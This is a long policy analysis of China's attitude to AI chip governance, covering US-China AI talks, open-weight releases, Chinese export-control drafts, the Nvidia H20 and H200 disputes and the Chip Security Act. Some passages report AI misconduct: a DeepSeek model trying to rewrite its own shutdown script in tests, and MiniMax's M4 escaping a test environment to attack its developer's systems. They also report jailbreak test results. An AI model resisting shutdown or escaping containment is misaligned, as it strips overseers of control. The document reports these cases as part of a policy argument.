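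The Asia Society paper offers another explanation for the slow progress, one that doesn't depend on Chinese motives. It finds that both governments have the gap between expertise and authority that Xiao Qian describes, and argues that without a body to bridge it, a leader's endorsement creates "a channel, not a process". The American body with the most expertise, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has only voluntary arrangements with AI companies. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director after four days. The paper expects real progress to take at least one to two years, starting with cyberattacks and biological misuse and extending to loss of control only in the most optimistic case. If the paper's explanation is right, some apparent Chinese reluctance may be a lack of qualified people with permission to negotiate.

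### The request that Washington has not made

The parallel approach works for measures that each country would take anyway, such as testing its own models for dangerous biological knowledge. A country gains from those tests even if the other does none, so neither needs to inspect the other. But chip checks matter most when a government would restrain itself only if its rival did the same. A parallel dialogue could therefore succeed for years without revealing whether China would accept verification. It might build the trust and technical contacts that verification needs, but it could also let both governments put off the question.

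The record is better evidence of China's willingness to talk. Beijing announced the May dialogue more formally than Washington did, accepted the September channel in talks that excluded its main grievance, and kept asking for cooperation after the United States tightened chip controls in November. This gives modest support to the second condition for risk reduction to be a sufficient motive, which is that Chinese leaders think domestic rules alone cannot meet the danger. The support is only modest because talks also bring prestige, information and a calmer relationship with Washington. The agreements do not show whether Chinese leaders see chips as the right point of control, or what they would give up for safety.

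American policy is part of the reason chips have been entirely absent from the agenda, both as something China might receive and as something it might agree to have checked. Washington has kept export controls out of the talks. On the day of the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it, BigGo Finance reported. An administration that rejects binding limits at home is badly placed to ask for inspections in Inner Mongolia, and Chinese experts such as Cai Cuihong insist on reciprocity.

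Smaller requests could begin to test China's position. The two governments could write down which incidents require a warning and how soon. Their experts could test the same model separately and compare results. Each government could then invite a few of the other's specialists to one civilian data centre to confirm a declared training run, without tying the visit to changes in export controls. If China agreed to such a visit, that would be much stronger evidence that it is willing to accept verification than anything it has agreed to so far. A refusal would be informative only if the United States had offered the same access to one of its own sites, because otherwise Beijing might be objecting to one-sided terms rather than to verification.

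## How Chinese policy treats the spread of dangerous AI to terrorists and criminals

Of the dangers from AI, Chinese and American officials find it easiest to discuss a terrorist or criminal getting hold of a powerful model. Semafor reported that Bessent's aim for the dialogue was to keep such models from "nonstate actors", and Chinese scholars such as Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao also see misuse as a good subject for cooperation. If any fear could persuade China to accept checks on its chips without a concession in return, this one seems a strong candidate. Beijing appears to share it, at least about cyberattacks, but its policies so far cover models and exports, not how people use chips.

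### The case for a shared interest

A group that used AI to shut down a power grid or make a dangerous pathogen could strike China or the United States. Neither government could rely on deterrence, because the group might have no territory or industry to retaliate against. Keeping attack tools from such groups would also make both countries safer and seems to leave the military balance unchanged, whereas China would be weaker if it destroyed missiles while the United States kept its own. China has cooperated against nuclear terrorism on similar grounds.

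Both governments also have reason to fear confusion about who is behind an attack. If criminals used AI to attack Chinese hospitals, Beijing might suspect Washington. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, quote Sun as saying that an incident channel requires only recognition of "shared vulnerabilities", not strategic trust. Sun thinks agreed contacts and procedures would help the two governments establish facts and intentions early in a crisis.

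The argument depends on both governments expecting to be victims, but Matt Sheehan's impression is that Chinese experts have worried less than Americans about terrorists using AI to build weapons. It also depends on prevention requiring little sacrifice from either country, which is doubtful for China. The easiest way for a criminal to get a capable model is to download one, and MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that Chinese models dominate the ranking of open ones, while the leading Western companies keep theirs closed. A rule against publishing dangerous models would therefore be a greater sacrifice for China than for the United States.

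### Chemical weapons, cyberattacks and Mythos

On 27 November 2025, China's State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control. It described as "increasingly prominent" the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals (those with both civilian and military uses), and called for reducing the proliferation risks associated with AI. It also mentioned a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently held with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Concordia AI believes this was the first policy document released directly by the central government to highlight the link between AI and dual-use chemicals.

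The sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention dangers from AI. Concordia AI suggests that the government may have wanted to highlight its role in the workshop, since other Chinese bodies had already discussed AI's biological and nuclear risks. If so, the passage is better evidence of China's diplomacy than of what its officials fear most. CAICT's report on AI safety, published the same week, did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, although the academy's president had publicly stressed the subject.

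Xiao Xi, a dean at China's Jilin University, warned in an essay summarised by Concordia AI that people could remove a model's safeguards by training it further, which would make it easier to obtain or reconstruct dangerous biological materials. Xiao Xi also noted that the Biological Weapons Convention has no binding verification system, and proposed stronger cooperation through the UN. These proposals concern biology, and a country could adopt them without changing anything in its data centres.

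Chinese institutions have studied cyberattacks much more closely. CAICT's tests of open-source coding models also found that the models refused fewer than 40% of requests disguised with advanced techniques and resisted malicious requests to rewrite code only 53.7% of the time. Around the same time, a team from Shanghai AI Lab and two other Chinese institutions tested seven leading models in more realistic conditions and found that none could get past real defences such as web application firewalls. The team concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat.

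Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 soon made that conclusion look dated. But the Chinese reaction was largely about the United States. In September, the state security minister warned more about what Americans could already do with such models than about who might get them next.

To Beijing, Anthropic's precautions also looked like an American advantage, because the limits that kept Mythos away from criminals also kept it away from Chinese defenders. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that in June the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its most powerful models, though the restrictions were later lifted. Preventing proliferation can therefore give one government an edge, since a government that restricts a model for good safety reasons also decides which countries can defend themselves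 with it.

### Why China supports open weights

Chinese developers have kept releasing open models, as Webster notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), although observers have predicted since DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025 that Beijing would eventually force them to close their models. According to MERICS, many Chinese companies publish their models hoping to attract researchers and developers worldwide. Columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times that China has spent almost two years getting the world "hooked" on its cheap, open models (*No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, 2026).

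DeepSeek argues that open release speeds up academic research, encourages economic innovation and lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Outside inspection is a real safety benefit because independent researchers can test a downloaded model without asking the developer's permission, though criminals can also use the model without permission.

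The developer also loses most of its control over safeguards. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall links this problem to the growing popularity of Chinese models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and ban a suspicious customer, but it can do neither once the customer has a copy. Concordia AI reported in late November 2026 that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them. These tests were for loss of control, not misuse, but anyone who downloads a model can also leave out filters against misuse.

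When Xi supported open source in July 2026, he also demanded security. Webster relates this to an old formula in Chinese policy, "equal emphasis on development and security", which appears in China's main regulation on generative AI. Webster thinks officials know that the two can conflict but insist on having both, and have not yet decided how to balance them for open weights. That same month, Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported that policy analysts were warning that a change in regulation might be imminent because Chinese models were catching up so quickly. Beijing could support openness at little risk to itself while those models were well behind.

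### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) invited comments until 15 November but required exporters to start registering immediately. They have to state who will receive the technology, in which country, and for what use.

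Chan's report and an official explanation by a commerce ministry spokesperson set out how the draft would treat the main cases:

| Technology or activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Export ban |
| Core technology of models trained on sensitive national data | Export ban |
| Agents for defence or critical infrastructure | Export ban |
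| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Licence |
| Models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities | Licence |
| Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad | Licence |
| Releasing AI technology as open source | Automatic licence or similar easing |
| Technology already in the public domain | No control |
| Foreign use through an app, website or programming interface | No control on the model as a technology export |

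The ministry gave safety as its first reason. The spokesperson said that if "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained tools for generating malicious code, they could threaten China's national security and the common security of humanity. The spokesperson also called on countries to work together against the proliferation of AI and the loss of control over it. This statement is better evidence than a scholar's essay because the ministry was explaining a rule it intends to enforce. But China gives up very little by banning exports of malware generators, since few legitimate companies sell them.

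Much of the rest of the draft looks like protection of a technological lead. It also covers solar manufacturing, gene therapy and the design of some AI and memory chips. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) spoke of preventing the "outflow of core technologies". A Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), also described the draft as one of Beijing's efforts to keep tools it considers vital to its competition with Washington.

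The ministry's promise to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced is the clearest sign that the catalogue's main purpose is not to prevent misuse. Terrorists can do harm with older technology that still works, so a ministry focused on misuse would keep a dangerous technology on the list until defences had improved, even if foreign competitors had caught up. The 2-trillion-parameter threshold is also a poor measure of danger, because a smaller model trained for hacking could do more harm than a large one trained for conversation.

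Yet neither safety nor commercial protection easily explains the treatment of open source. A Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign bank's servers, even though it would know who the customer was. If the company published the same model for everyone, including criminals and foreign competitors, the licence would be automatic. The ministry said companies could go ahead with these exports almost as soon as they reported them. Automatic licensing presumably does not apply to the banned technologies, but the ministry's explanation leaves unclear whether a general-purpose model that writes malware well would count as one.

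Because the draft exempts technology already in the public domain, it would not restrict copies already in circulation, including those of the open-source coding models that CAICT rated as high risk. A few days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that another model from Z.ai, one of the developers CAICT had examined, was available to download.

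An automatic licence still gives the state advance notice and a procedure it could tighten. Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off open models, though it is not doing so. On 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The draft is probably an industrial and national security measure with a sincere but narrow provision against misuse. It has also given Beijing an early system for controlling releases, which officials could make much stricter if they came to see open weights as a serious danger.

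### Developers begin to hold models back

Some Chinese companies have already gone further than the draft requires. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a risk policy under which it will approve online use and the release of weights separately, so a model approved for the company's website would not automatically qualify for download. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the conditions include restrictions on releasing weights.

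MiniMax held back part of its new M4 model, which has 2.7 trillion parameters. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports the company as saying that M4 had broken published encryption schemes that no one had previously reported breaking, and had found many serious, unknown flaws in widely used software. M4 had also combined vulnerabilities to escape a test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems. About a year earlier, the Shanghai team had found that no model could get past a firewall.

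MiniMax restricted some of these capabilities in the public version and will offer them to a limited number of approved research institutions in China. The company gave up some openness for safety, which is stronger evidence of responsibility than a promise. But foreign defenders will lack access to the restricted capabilities, as Chinese defenders did with Mythos. MiniMax may also have had the draft controls in mind, since M4 is above the size threshold.

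Before releasing a model's weights, DeepSeek will compare the model with the strongest one already available for download and with leading closed models. This makes sense for a single decision, because publishing a model adds little danger if criminals can already download an equally capable one. But the method has a weakness that company policies can't easily fix. If a less careful developer published a much more dangerous model, every other developer using the same comparison would find it easier to justify a similar release.

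The Chinese government could solve this among its own companies with a common standard. It could not do so for developers in other countries, which gives Beijing a good reason to want an international agreement. But such an agreement would cover the release of model weights, and much of it would need no inspections, because anyone who found the download page could see that a company had published a forbidden model.

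### How few chips a released model needs

A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in four bits (half a byte), takes up about 500 gigabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, has 1,128 gigabytes in total. That is enough to hold the model and leave about 628 gigabytes for the data it needs while answering requests. Storing parameters in four bits can make a model slightly less accurate, but that would not stop someone from using it for an attack.

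Larger models would not need much more hardware. A model at the Chinese draft's threshold of 2 trillion parameters would take up about 1,000 gigabytes and just fit on one server. M4 would need about 1,350 gigabytes, so a group that had its weights could run it on two servers.

Eight chips in an office are far too few for satellites to detect, and rules for large training clusters would not apply to them. Governments could lower the threshold, but if all of the world's roughly 20.2 million leading AI chips were in eight-chip servers, they would have about 2.5 million servers to watch. Most would belong to ordinary businesses, universities and cloud companies. A criminal could also rent one for a few days.

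Computing power still limits the scale of some attacks. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July worked as a swarm of 700, and a gang that wanted thousands of agents attacking at once would need many more chips than one that wanted a few. This limit is much less useful against biological weapons, where the main danger is that a model gives a small group expertise it lacks. A single server might be able to do that in an afternoon.

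### What chip features could still do

Location checks could help find stolen or smuggled chips, if the chips had the feature. They would catch only groups that acquired chips illegally, so they would miss a gang that rented a server under a false name, which would look like any other customer.

Checks on cloud customers are therefore more promising. Sun proposes background checks, which cloud companies could extend to customers who suddenly rent hundreds of chips to run a model. These checks would rely mostly on identity and payment records and need no new hardware. Attestation could also prove which software a customer had loaded. But a list of forbidden models would be easy to evade, because changing even one parameter changes a model's fingerprint. The cloud company would instead have to permit only approved software, which would heavily burden civilian users and come close to what Cai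 Cuihong warned against.

Metering and expiring licences could limit who trains the next dangerous model. A government could allow a very large training run only if the developer agreed to test the model before releasing it. This would work well against a company trying to avoid oversight, but terrorists are unlikely to train a frontier model from scratch. Beijing also knows who China's leading developers are and can give them orders directly. It would need checks on chips mainly to cover training it couldn't otherwise see, or to reassure a foreign government that doubted its control over Chinese companies.

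Chips may be most useful for protecting models that developers have decided not to publish. The hardware used for attestation can also keep a model encrypted until the chip proves that it is running approved software. A thief who copied the encrypted files could not use them without the key. This reduces a danger not covered by rules on publication, since a stolen model may circulate privately for months before anyone notices. But China could adopt the feature with its own keys and without outside checks.

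### Where the proliferation motive leads

Controls on weights and access work earlier and more directly. A developer that has not published a model's weights can withdraw a dangerous capability at any time and still let trusted researchers use the model while others fix the weaknesses it has found. The main drawback is that these controls must be in place before release, because publication cannot be reversed.

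Lim and Kok report that in September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of copying the abilities of American models by collecting the models' output. China called the accusation groundless. If companies can do this, a capability that an American laboratory has restricted could reappear in a Chinese model that anyone can download. Each country's safety would then depend partly on the other's rules for access and release, which would give American and Chinese officials a practical reason to negotiate those rules.

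Governments can also control the materials and laboratory methods used to make biological and chemical weapons. The October draft would ban exports of certain technologies involving disease-causing microorganisms. The ministry justified the ban as protecting both China and humanity. Even with excellent instructions from an AI model, a terrorist would still have to obtain the organisms and equipment.

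Fear of AI spreading to terrorists and criminals gives China little reason, by itself, to accept foreign checks on its chips. Chip governance would help mainly with models that nobody has yet trained, attacks that need a great deal of computing power, and the protection of unpublished weights. Models already in circulation call for better defences, checks on cloud customers and control of dangerous materials. For the next Chinese model, the obvious step is a stricter release rule, which Beijing could impose on its own companies without admitting foreign inspectors.

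## How China has responded to chip controls and proposed chip features

Beijing's dealings with Nvidia are more direct evidence of its attitude to chip governance than Chinese officials' statements about models or terrorists, because they concern the chips themselves. In July 2025, China's internet regulator accused Nvidia of selling chips that someone abroad might track and switch off. In 2026, the government let in only a small share of the more powerful chips that Washington had licensed for sale. Beijing had other possible reasons for what looks like a refusal of chip governance in both cases. The chips came from an American company under American rules meant to limit China's computing power, and Beijing also had its own chip industry to protect.

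### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, limiting its performance to comply with US export controls. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where exported AI chips end up. In the original text, the sponsors said such mechanisms could help detect smuggling (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In mid-July Washington let Nvidia resume selling the H20 in China, and on 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company.

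TRT World quotes the Cyberspace Administration as saying that serious security problems with Nvidia's chips had come to light and that US lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips. The regulator also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and "remote shutdown" was mature. It cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), a Xinhua report published by China Daily, adds that Nvidia had to supply proof along with its explanation.

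The regulator cited statements by Americans but no engineering findings from an H20. Those statements did not show that the H20 contained the technology, since a technology can be mature without being in a particular chip, and the bill was not yet law. The regulator's reliance on them is awkward for supporters of chip governance, because an American researcher who argues that existing chips could support remote controls also gives Beijing grounds to distrust the chips it already has.

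Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia denied its chips had backdoors giving anyone remote access or control. The company's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia was answering people in Beijing as well as American policymakers who wanted to require such switches.

A denial from Nvidia could not have settled whether its chips allowed hidden access. To rule that out, Chinese engineers would have to examine the chip's design, its firmware and every later update, and even then they might miss something. If governance features went into Huawei's Ascend chips, the United States would have to make much the same demands of Huawei that China made of Nvidia in 2025.

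A location check can be a disclosed function that returns a chip's rough position and cannot stop the chip, so it need not be a backdoor. But the regulator mentioned tracking and shutdown together, and a customer who can't read the firmware has to trust the manufacturer's claim that the chip can be tracked but not shut down.

Chinese commentators supported the regulator without claiming it had proved its case. In CTILS's *Experts* (2025), a commentary published the day after the summons, experts spoke of "zero tolerance" for backdoor risks and said the risks would badly hurt Nvidia's global business "if validated". One of them, Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, called the summons normal international practice.

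The regulator's complaint was about the security of Chinese users' networks and data. It did not address whether tracking chips might make AI safer, because nobody had offered tracking to China for that purpose. The episode is therefore strong evidence that Beijing dislikes foreign control over its computers, which few people doubted, but much weaker evidence of how it would respond to a safety agreement.

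### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is now close to becoming law. A committee voted 42 to 0 for it (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) in March 2026 (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed adding it and other chip measures to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). On 9 December The Business Times reported that the House's final version of the defence bill included it and that Congress was on track to pass the package within days (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump to sign the defence bill with almost anything in it, because he wants the military spending (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress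 eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

The most detailed recent wording is in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which the bill's House sponsor offered in June, though the final text may differ. The June version would give the Commerce Department 210 days to recommend mechanisms, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to impose them. If the bill became law in mid-December 2026, exported AI chips would need some form of check by December 2027.

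Commerce could choose among several methods:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular confirmation by a trusted company, usually one with its headquarters in the United States, that it still controls all the chips
- location checks using signals between the chip and a trusted server
- any other method that reliably shows the chip has not gone to a forbidden destination

The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so the party being inspected could remove incriminating items before the auditors arrived.

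Supporters of the bill say it answers the fear of remote shutdown. *The Chip Security Act*, by the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, says that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The June text says only that nothing in the section directs the Commerce secretary to require a kill switch, or a mechanism that would stop a chip from working outside a set area. This does not ban such features, and the same passage preserves the secretary's other enforcement powers. Commerce would also have to study ways of preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, and could later require stronger mechanisms. A Chinese official who already suspected remote shutdown would probably care about the difference between not requiring a kill switch and banning one, even if an American company might regard it as a legal quibble.

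The bill would also do little for AI safety, because a chip's location does not reveal what it is training. The June text exempts chips inside the United States, so China's imports would be monitored but China would learn nothing about American laboratories. The bill therefore lacks the reciprocity that Cai Cuihong considers essential.

One provision would let Commerce waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and that export controls had not dealt with the volume of foreign chips without such checks. The drafters evidently foresaw that buyers might switch to those chips, most obviously Huawei's.

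The 2025 summons was an early Chinese response to the idea behind the bill, since the regulator mentioned the lawmakers' calls for tracking. But it came well before the June 2026 wording on kill switches, and Beijing's reaction to that wording would help show what it objects to. If its main worry was remote shutdown, a check that could only report a location should bother it less. If it objected just as strongly, its concern would more likely be the location data itself or American control over it.

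### Why so few H200s reached China

The H200 is a much more powerful chip than the H20, and China's handling of it is better evidence of its motives because this time Washington was willing to sell. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, the United States began reviewing applications to export the H200 case by case in January 2026, subject to security conditions. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

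Beijing then let in far fewer chips than these companies wanted. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported in July that companies would have to tell the government how many chips they wanted and why, and that the total might be below 200,000. Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, said that was less than half of what they had requested. A week later Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that deliveries were still negligible. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

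James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips. Ten companies could therefore have imported up to a million, but if each had received 10,000, only 100,000 would have entered mainland China. AsiaOne reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were meanwhile waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia said, without explaining why, that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had no current plans to resume.

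Chinese officials could have held back these chips for at least three reasons: they feared hidden access, feared depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off, or wanted to keep customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. The Straits Times mentions both cybersecurity and protection of the domestic industry. These motives overlap but would lead to somewhat different policies.

Officials worried mainly about hidden access would focus on keeping foreign chips out of ministries, banks and power grids, largely regardless of Huawei's output. Officials protecting Huawei would admit enough foreign chips to do what domestic ones could not yet do, and make each buyer explain its need. The second policy is closer to what happened. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while remaining focused on self-sufficiency.

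James also reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. This is a poor defence against remote shutdown, because a Chinese company's H200s in an overseas data centre would be at least as exposed to American interference as those in Shanghai. Keeping American chips off mainland networks has some security benefit, but it also leaves mainland demand to domestic suppliers, and James reports that Chinese-made chips were already taking over the market.

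The quota could still partly reflect security concerns. A country with 100,000 suspect chips would lose much less from a remote shutdown than a country with a million. Washington can also cut China off without a backdoor, by stopping sales. TC260 listed both dangers in the 2026 version of its Safety Framework. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills under consideration alongside the Chip Security Act, would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Blackwell, Nvidia's generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Beijing can reasonably cite the bill as proof that dependence is risky.

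Industrial policy and fear of dependence probably explain most of the shortfall, with backdoors a lesser concern. If so, the H200 episode is weak evidence that Beijing rejects chip checks. Even with a guarantee that the H200 had no tracking features, the chips would probably have stayed in warehouses in Hong Kong. But a government that turns away useful chips to help Huawei is likely to resist any scheme that makes Huawei's chips more expensive, slower or harder to sell.

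Because these imports are small, the least demanding kind of acceptance, in which China tolerates features on foreign chips, is also less valuable. Even 100,000 H200s would provide only slightly more computing power than Huawei's data centre at Horinger, which runs entirely on Ascend chips. Older and smuggled Nvidia chips add to the foreign share, but while legal shipments are halted, location checks on new American exports would cover little of the computing power that China adds.

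### A policy of denial

As far as is publicly known, every chip feature the US government has sought for chips abroad has come from a policy of keeping advanced chips away from China. The Chip Security Act's test is whether a chip has reached a "destination of concern", which includes China because it is under a US arms embargo. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three chip bills in the package, summarised them as "Don't send chips to China", don't send chipmaking equipment there, and put a tag on every chip that leaves the United States (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

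The section of Huizenga's June amendment that sets up chip checks also orders an annual Pentagon report on how the missile branch of China's military uses AI and exploits access to American semiconductors. Nothing in the section would suggest to a Chinese diplomat that China and the United States face a common danger.

Nvidia's own tracking software now supports the same policy. Faisal reports that the company announced on 30 November that specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, so this could affect them even if no chips enter China. The software is a disclosed condition of sale rather than a backdoor, but officials in Beijing who were told in 2025 that Nvidia's chips gave nobody remote access may feel their suspicions were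 justified.

The purpose of chip monitoring matters because it determines who benefits. The original bill offered more flexible export controls and larger shipments to "international partners" in return for better tracking. China would be monitored while other countries got the extra chips. Under a safety agreement, China might instead gain assurance that no American laboratory was secretly running a reckless training project. Its objections to tracking for export controls therefore don't show that it would reject monitoring for safety.

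A location signal collected for a safety agreement could also help Washington enforce sanctions or, in a war, choose targets. Beijing would therefore have reason to worry even if the system's designers were sincere about safety. Changing the system's purpose to safety would also require changing who receives the data, how precise it is and who can alter the firmware.

### Official positions on checking computing power

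Beijing has objected to backdoors and to being denied chips, but its position on checking computing power for safety is much less clear. The 2023 Initiative, the Action Plan and Xi's July 2026 speech neither propose nor reject outside checks on computing power. China and the United States also did not put chip checks on the agenda of their 2026 talks, so Chinese negotiators had no specific offer to answer.

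It is unclear whether a Chinese ministry or regulator has taken a position outside the main texts, for example in a technical standard or a submission to an international body. Such a document could matter more than another speech by a leader, particularly if it came from the industry ministry or the Cyberspace Administration, whose officials would have to run the checks. For now, the lack of a position in the main texts is better treated as an unanswered question than as a refusal.

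### Hardware checks as such, or American control of them

The H20 dispute is consistent with two explanations of Chinese policy. Beijing may object to any hardware check, because a feature that reports on a chip creates a security weakness and exposes facilities it wants to keep private. Or it may object specifically to checks that Washington designs, controls and applies only to other countries. In that case, nobody has yet tested how Beijing would respond to a jointly designed safety scheme.

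Several kinds of evidence would fit one account better than the other:

| Evidence | If Beijing rejects hardware checks as such | If Beijing rejects American control |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about tracking in Nvidia chips | Expected | Expected |
| Location or attestation features required in Chinese chips, with Chinese keys | Surprising | Unsurprising |
| Interest in a scheme with shared keys that also covers American chips | Surprising | Expected, at least as a basis for talks |
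| Refusal of such a scheme | Expected | Surprising |

The complaints about Nvidia don't help decide between the two accounts, because both accounts predict them. The same is true of state-media criticism of American chip bills, however angry or frequent.

Chinese rules requiring similar features in domestic chips would be more useful. If Beijing ordered Huawei to build a location check into its Ascend chips, it could no longer argue convincingly that such features are inherently unsafe. The government would have some reason to do this, at least to find stolen chips and protect training runs from tampering. It is not established whether China already requires such features.

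Beijing already collects some of the same information on paper. Companies that want H200s have to tell officials how many they need and why. Under the export controls proposed in October 2026, exporters would have to provide similar details. These rules show that China, like the United States, wants to know where important computing technology goes, which is modest evidence that Beijing doesn't consider tracking illegitimate in itself. But a form submitted to a Chinese ministry gives foreigners no information and adds no function to a chip.

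A Chinese mandate for location checks could show that hardware checks are technically and politically acceptable inside China. Beijing might still refuse to let foreigners see the results, whether or not Chinese engineers had helped design the system. Many governments, quite possibly including the American one, would feel the same way about their most valuable data centres. Finding out whether China would share the readings would take an offer from outside the country.

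The offer would have to differ from the Chip Security Act on the points Chinese experts are most likely to object to. American and Chinese engineers could publish the design of a location check, examine the firmware together and require both countries to sign any change to it. The feature would be unable to stop the chip, and it would also apply to some chips in American data centres. If Beijing rejected this offer without proposing changes, it would be hard to argue that it objects only to American control. If it negotiated over the keys or the precision of the location, it would be showing an interest in chip checks that it has not shown before.

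The evidence slightly favours the view that China objects mainly to American control. The summons followed calls by US lawmakers for tracking, Cai objects to rules that the United States defines alone, and Beijing uses end-use declarations of its own. But a general refusal of foreign access is at least as plausible as a willingness to join a shared scheme, and the Nvidia disputes don't rule it out. A trial on newly imported chips would have been the easiest way to find out. Legal shipments of the H200 have stopped and Congress is close to banning sales of more advanced chips, so a trial would now have to use either Nvidia chips already in China or Huawei's chips, which Beijing has more reason to protect.

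## Whether fear of catastrophe has led China to accept controls before

The Nvidia disputes don't settle how China would respond to a jointly designed scheme, but China has faced comparable decisions about other dangerous technologies. It stopped nuclear testing, let international inspectors into its chemical plants and helped remove weapons-grade uranium from Africa, yet it still refuses to negotiate over the size of its nuclear arsenal. These decisions are useful evidence about chips if we can tell how much China gave up and whether fear of catastrophe was the reason.

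### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. China signed it on 24 September 1996, after two and a half years of negotiations in Geneva. In *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, Arnett calls China's acceptance a watershed in its arms control policy. In *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, Gallagher (2019) calls the treaty the first legally binding limit that China accepted on its own nuclear weapons.

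The limit was a real sacrifice for China. By 1996 it had carried out 46 nuclear tests, compared with 1,030 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union and Russia. A country with fewer test results can be less confident that a warhead will still work after its core is altered. Experts from China's weapons laboratory and its army told Gallagher's sources that ending tests would at least slow the development of new warheads, including ones small enough for a single missile to carry several.

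China also had to decide what inspections to accept. The treaty provides for an international network of stations that detect explosions from a distance, and for on-site inspections after suspicious events. Gallagher finds that China accepted the need for both but worried about who would supply the evidence used to justify an inspection. The United States had reconnaissance satellites and remote sensors that China lacked, and Beijing feared that powerful countries would use inspections to spy. It therefore asked for stricter rules on starting an inspection. It also asked for the international network to have its own satellites, but this was not agreed.

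In the final year China gave way on much of this. It compromised on the rules for inspections and let governments cite their own intelligence alongside data from the network. It also dropped its demands that all nuclear powers pledge not to use the weapons first and that "peaceful" nuclear explosions be exempt. Sha Zukang, China's disarmament ambassador, still complained about the role of national intelligence after the treaty was adopted, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank.

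A chip agreement would probably revive this dispute. The United States would be best placed to spot an undeclared Chinese data centre, and Beijing would again suspect that a request to inspect it was a pretext for spying. The test ban suggests that China can accept inspections based partly on American intelligence, at least when an international body acts as an intermediary.

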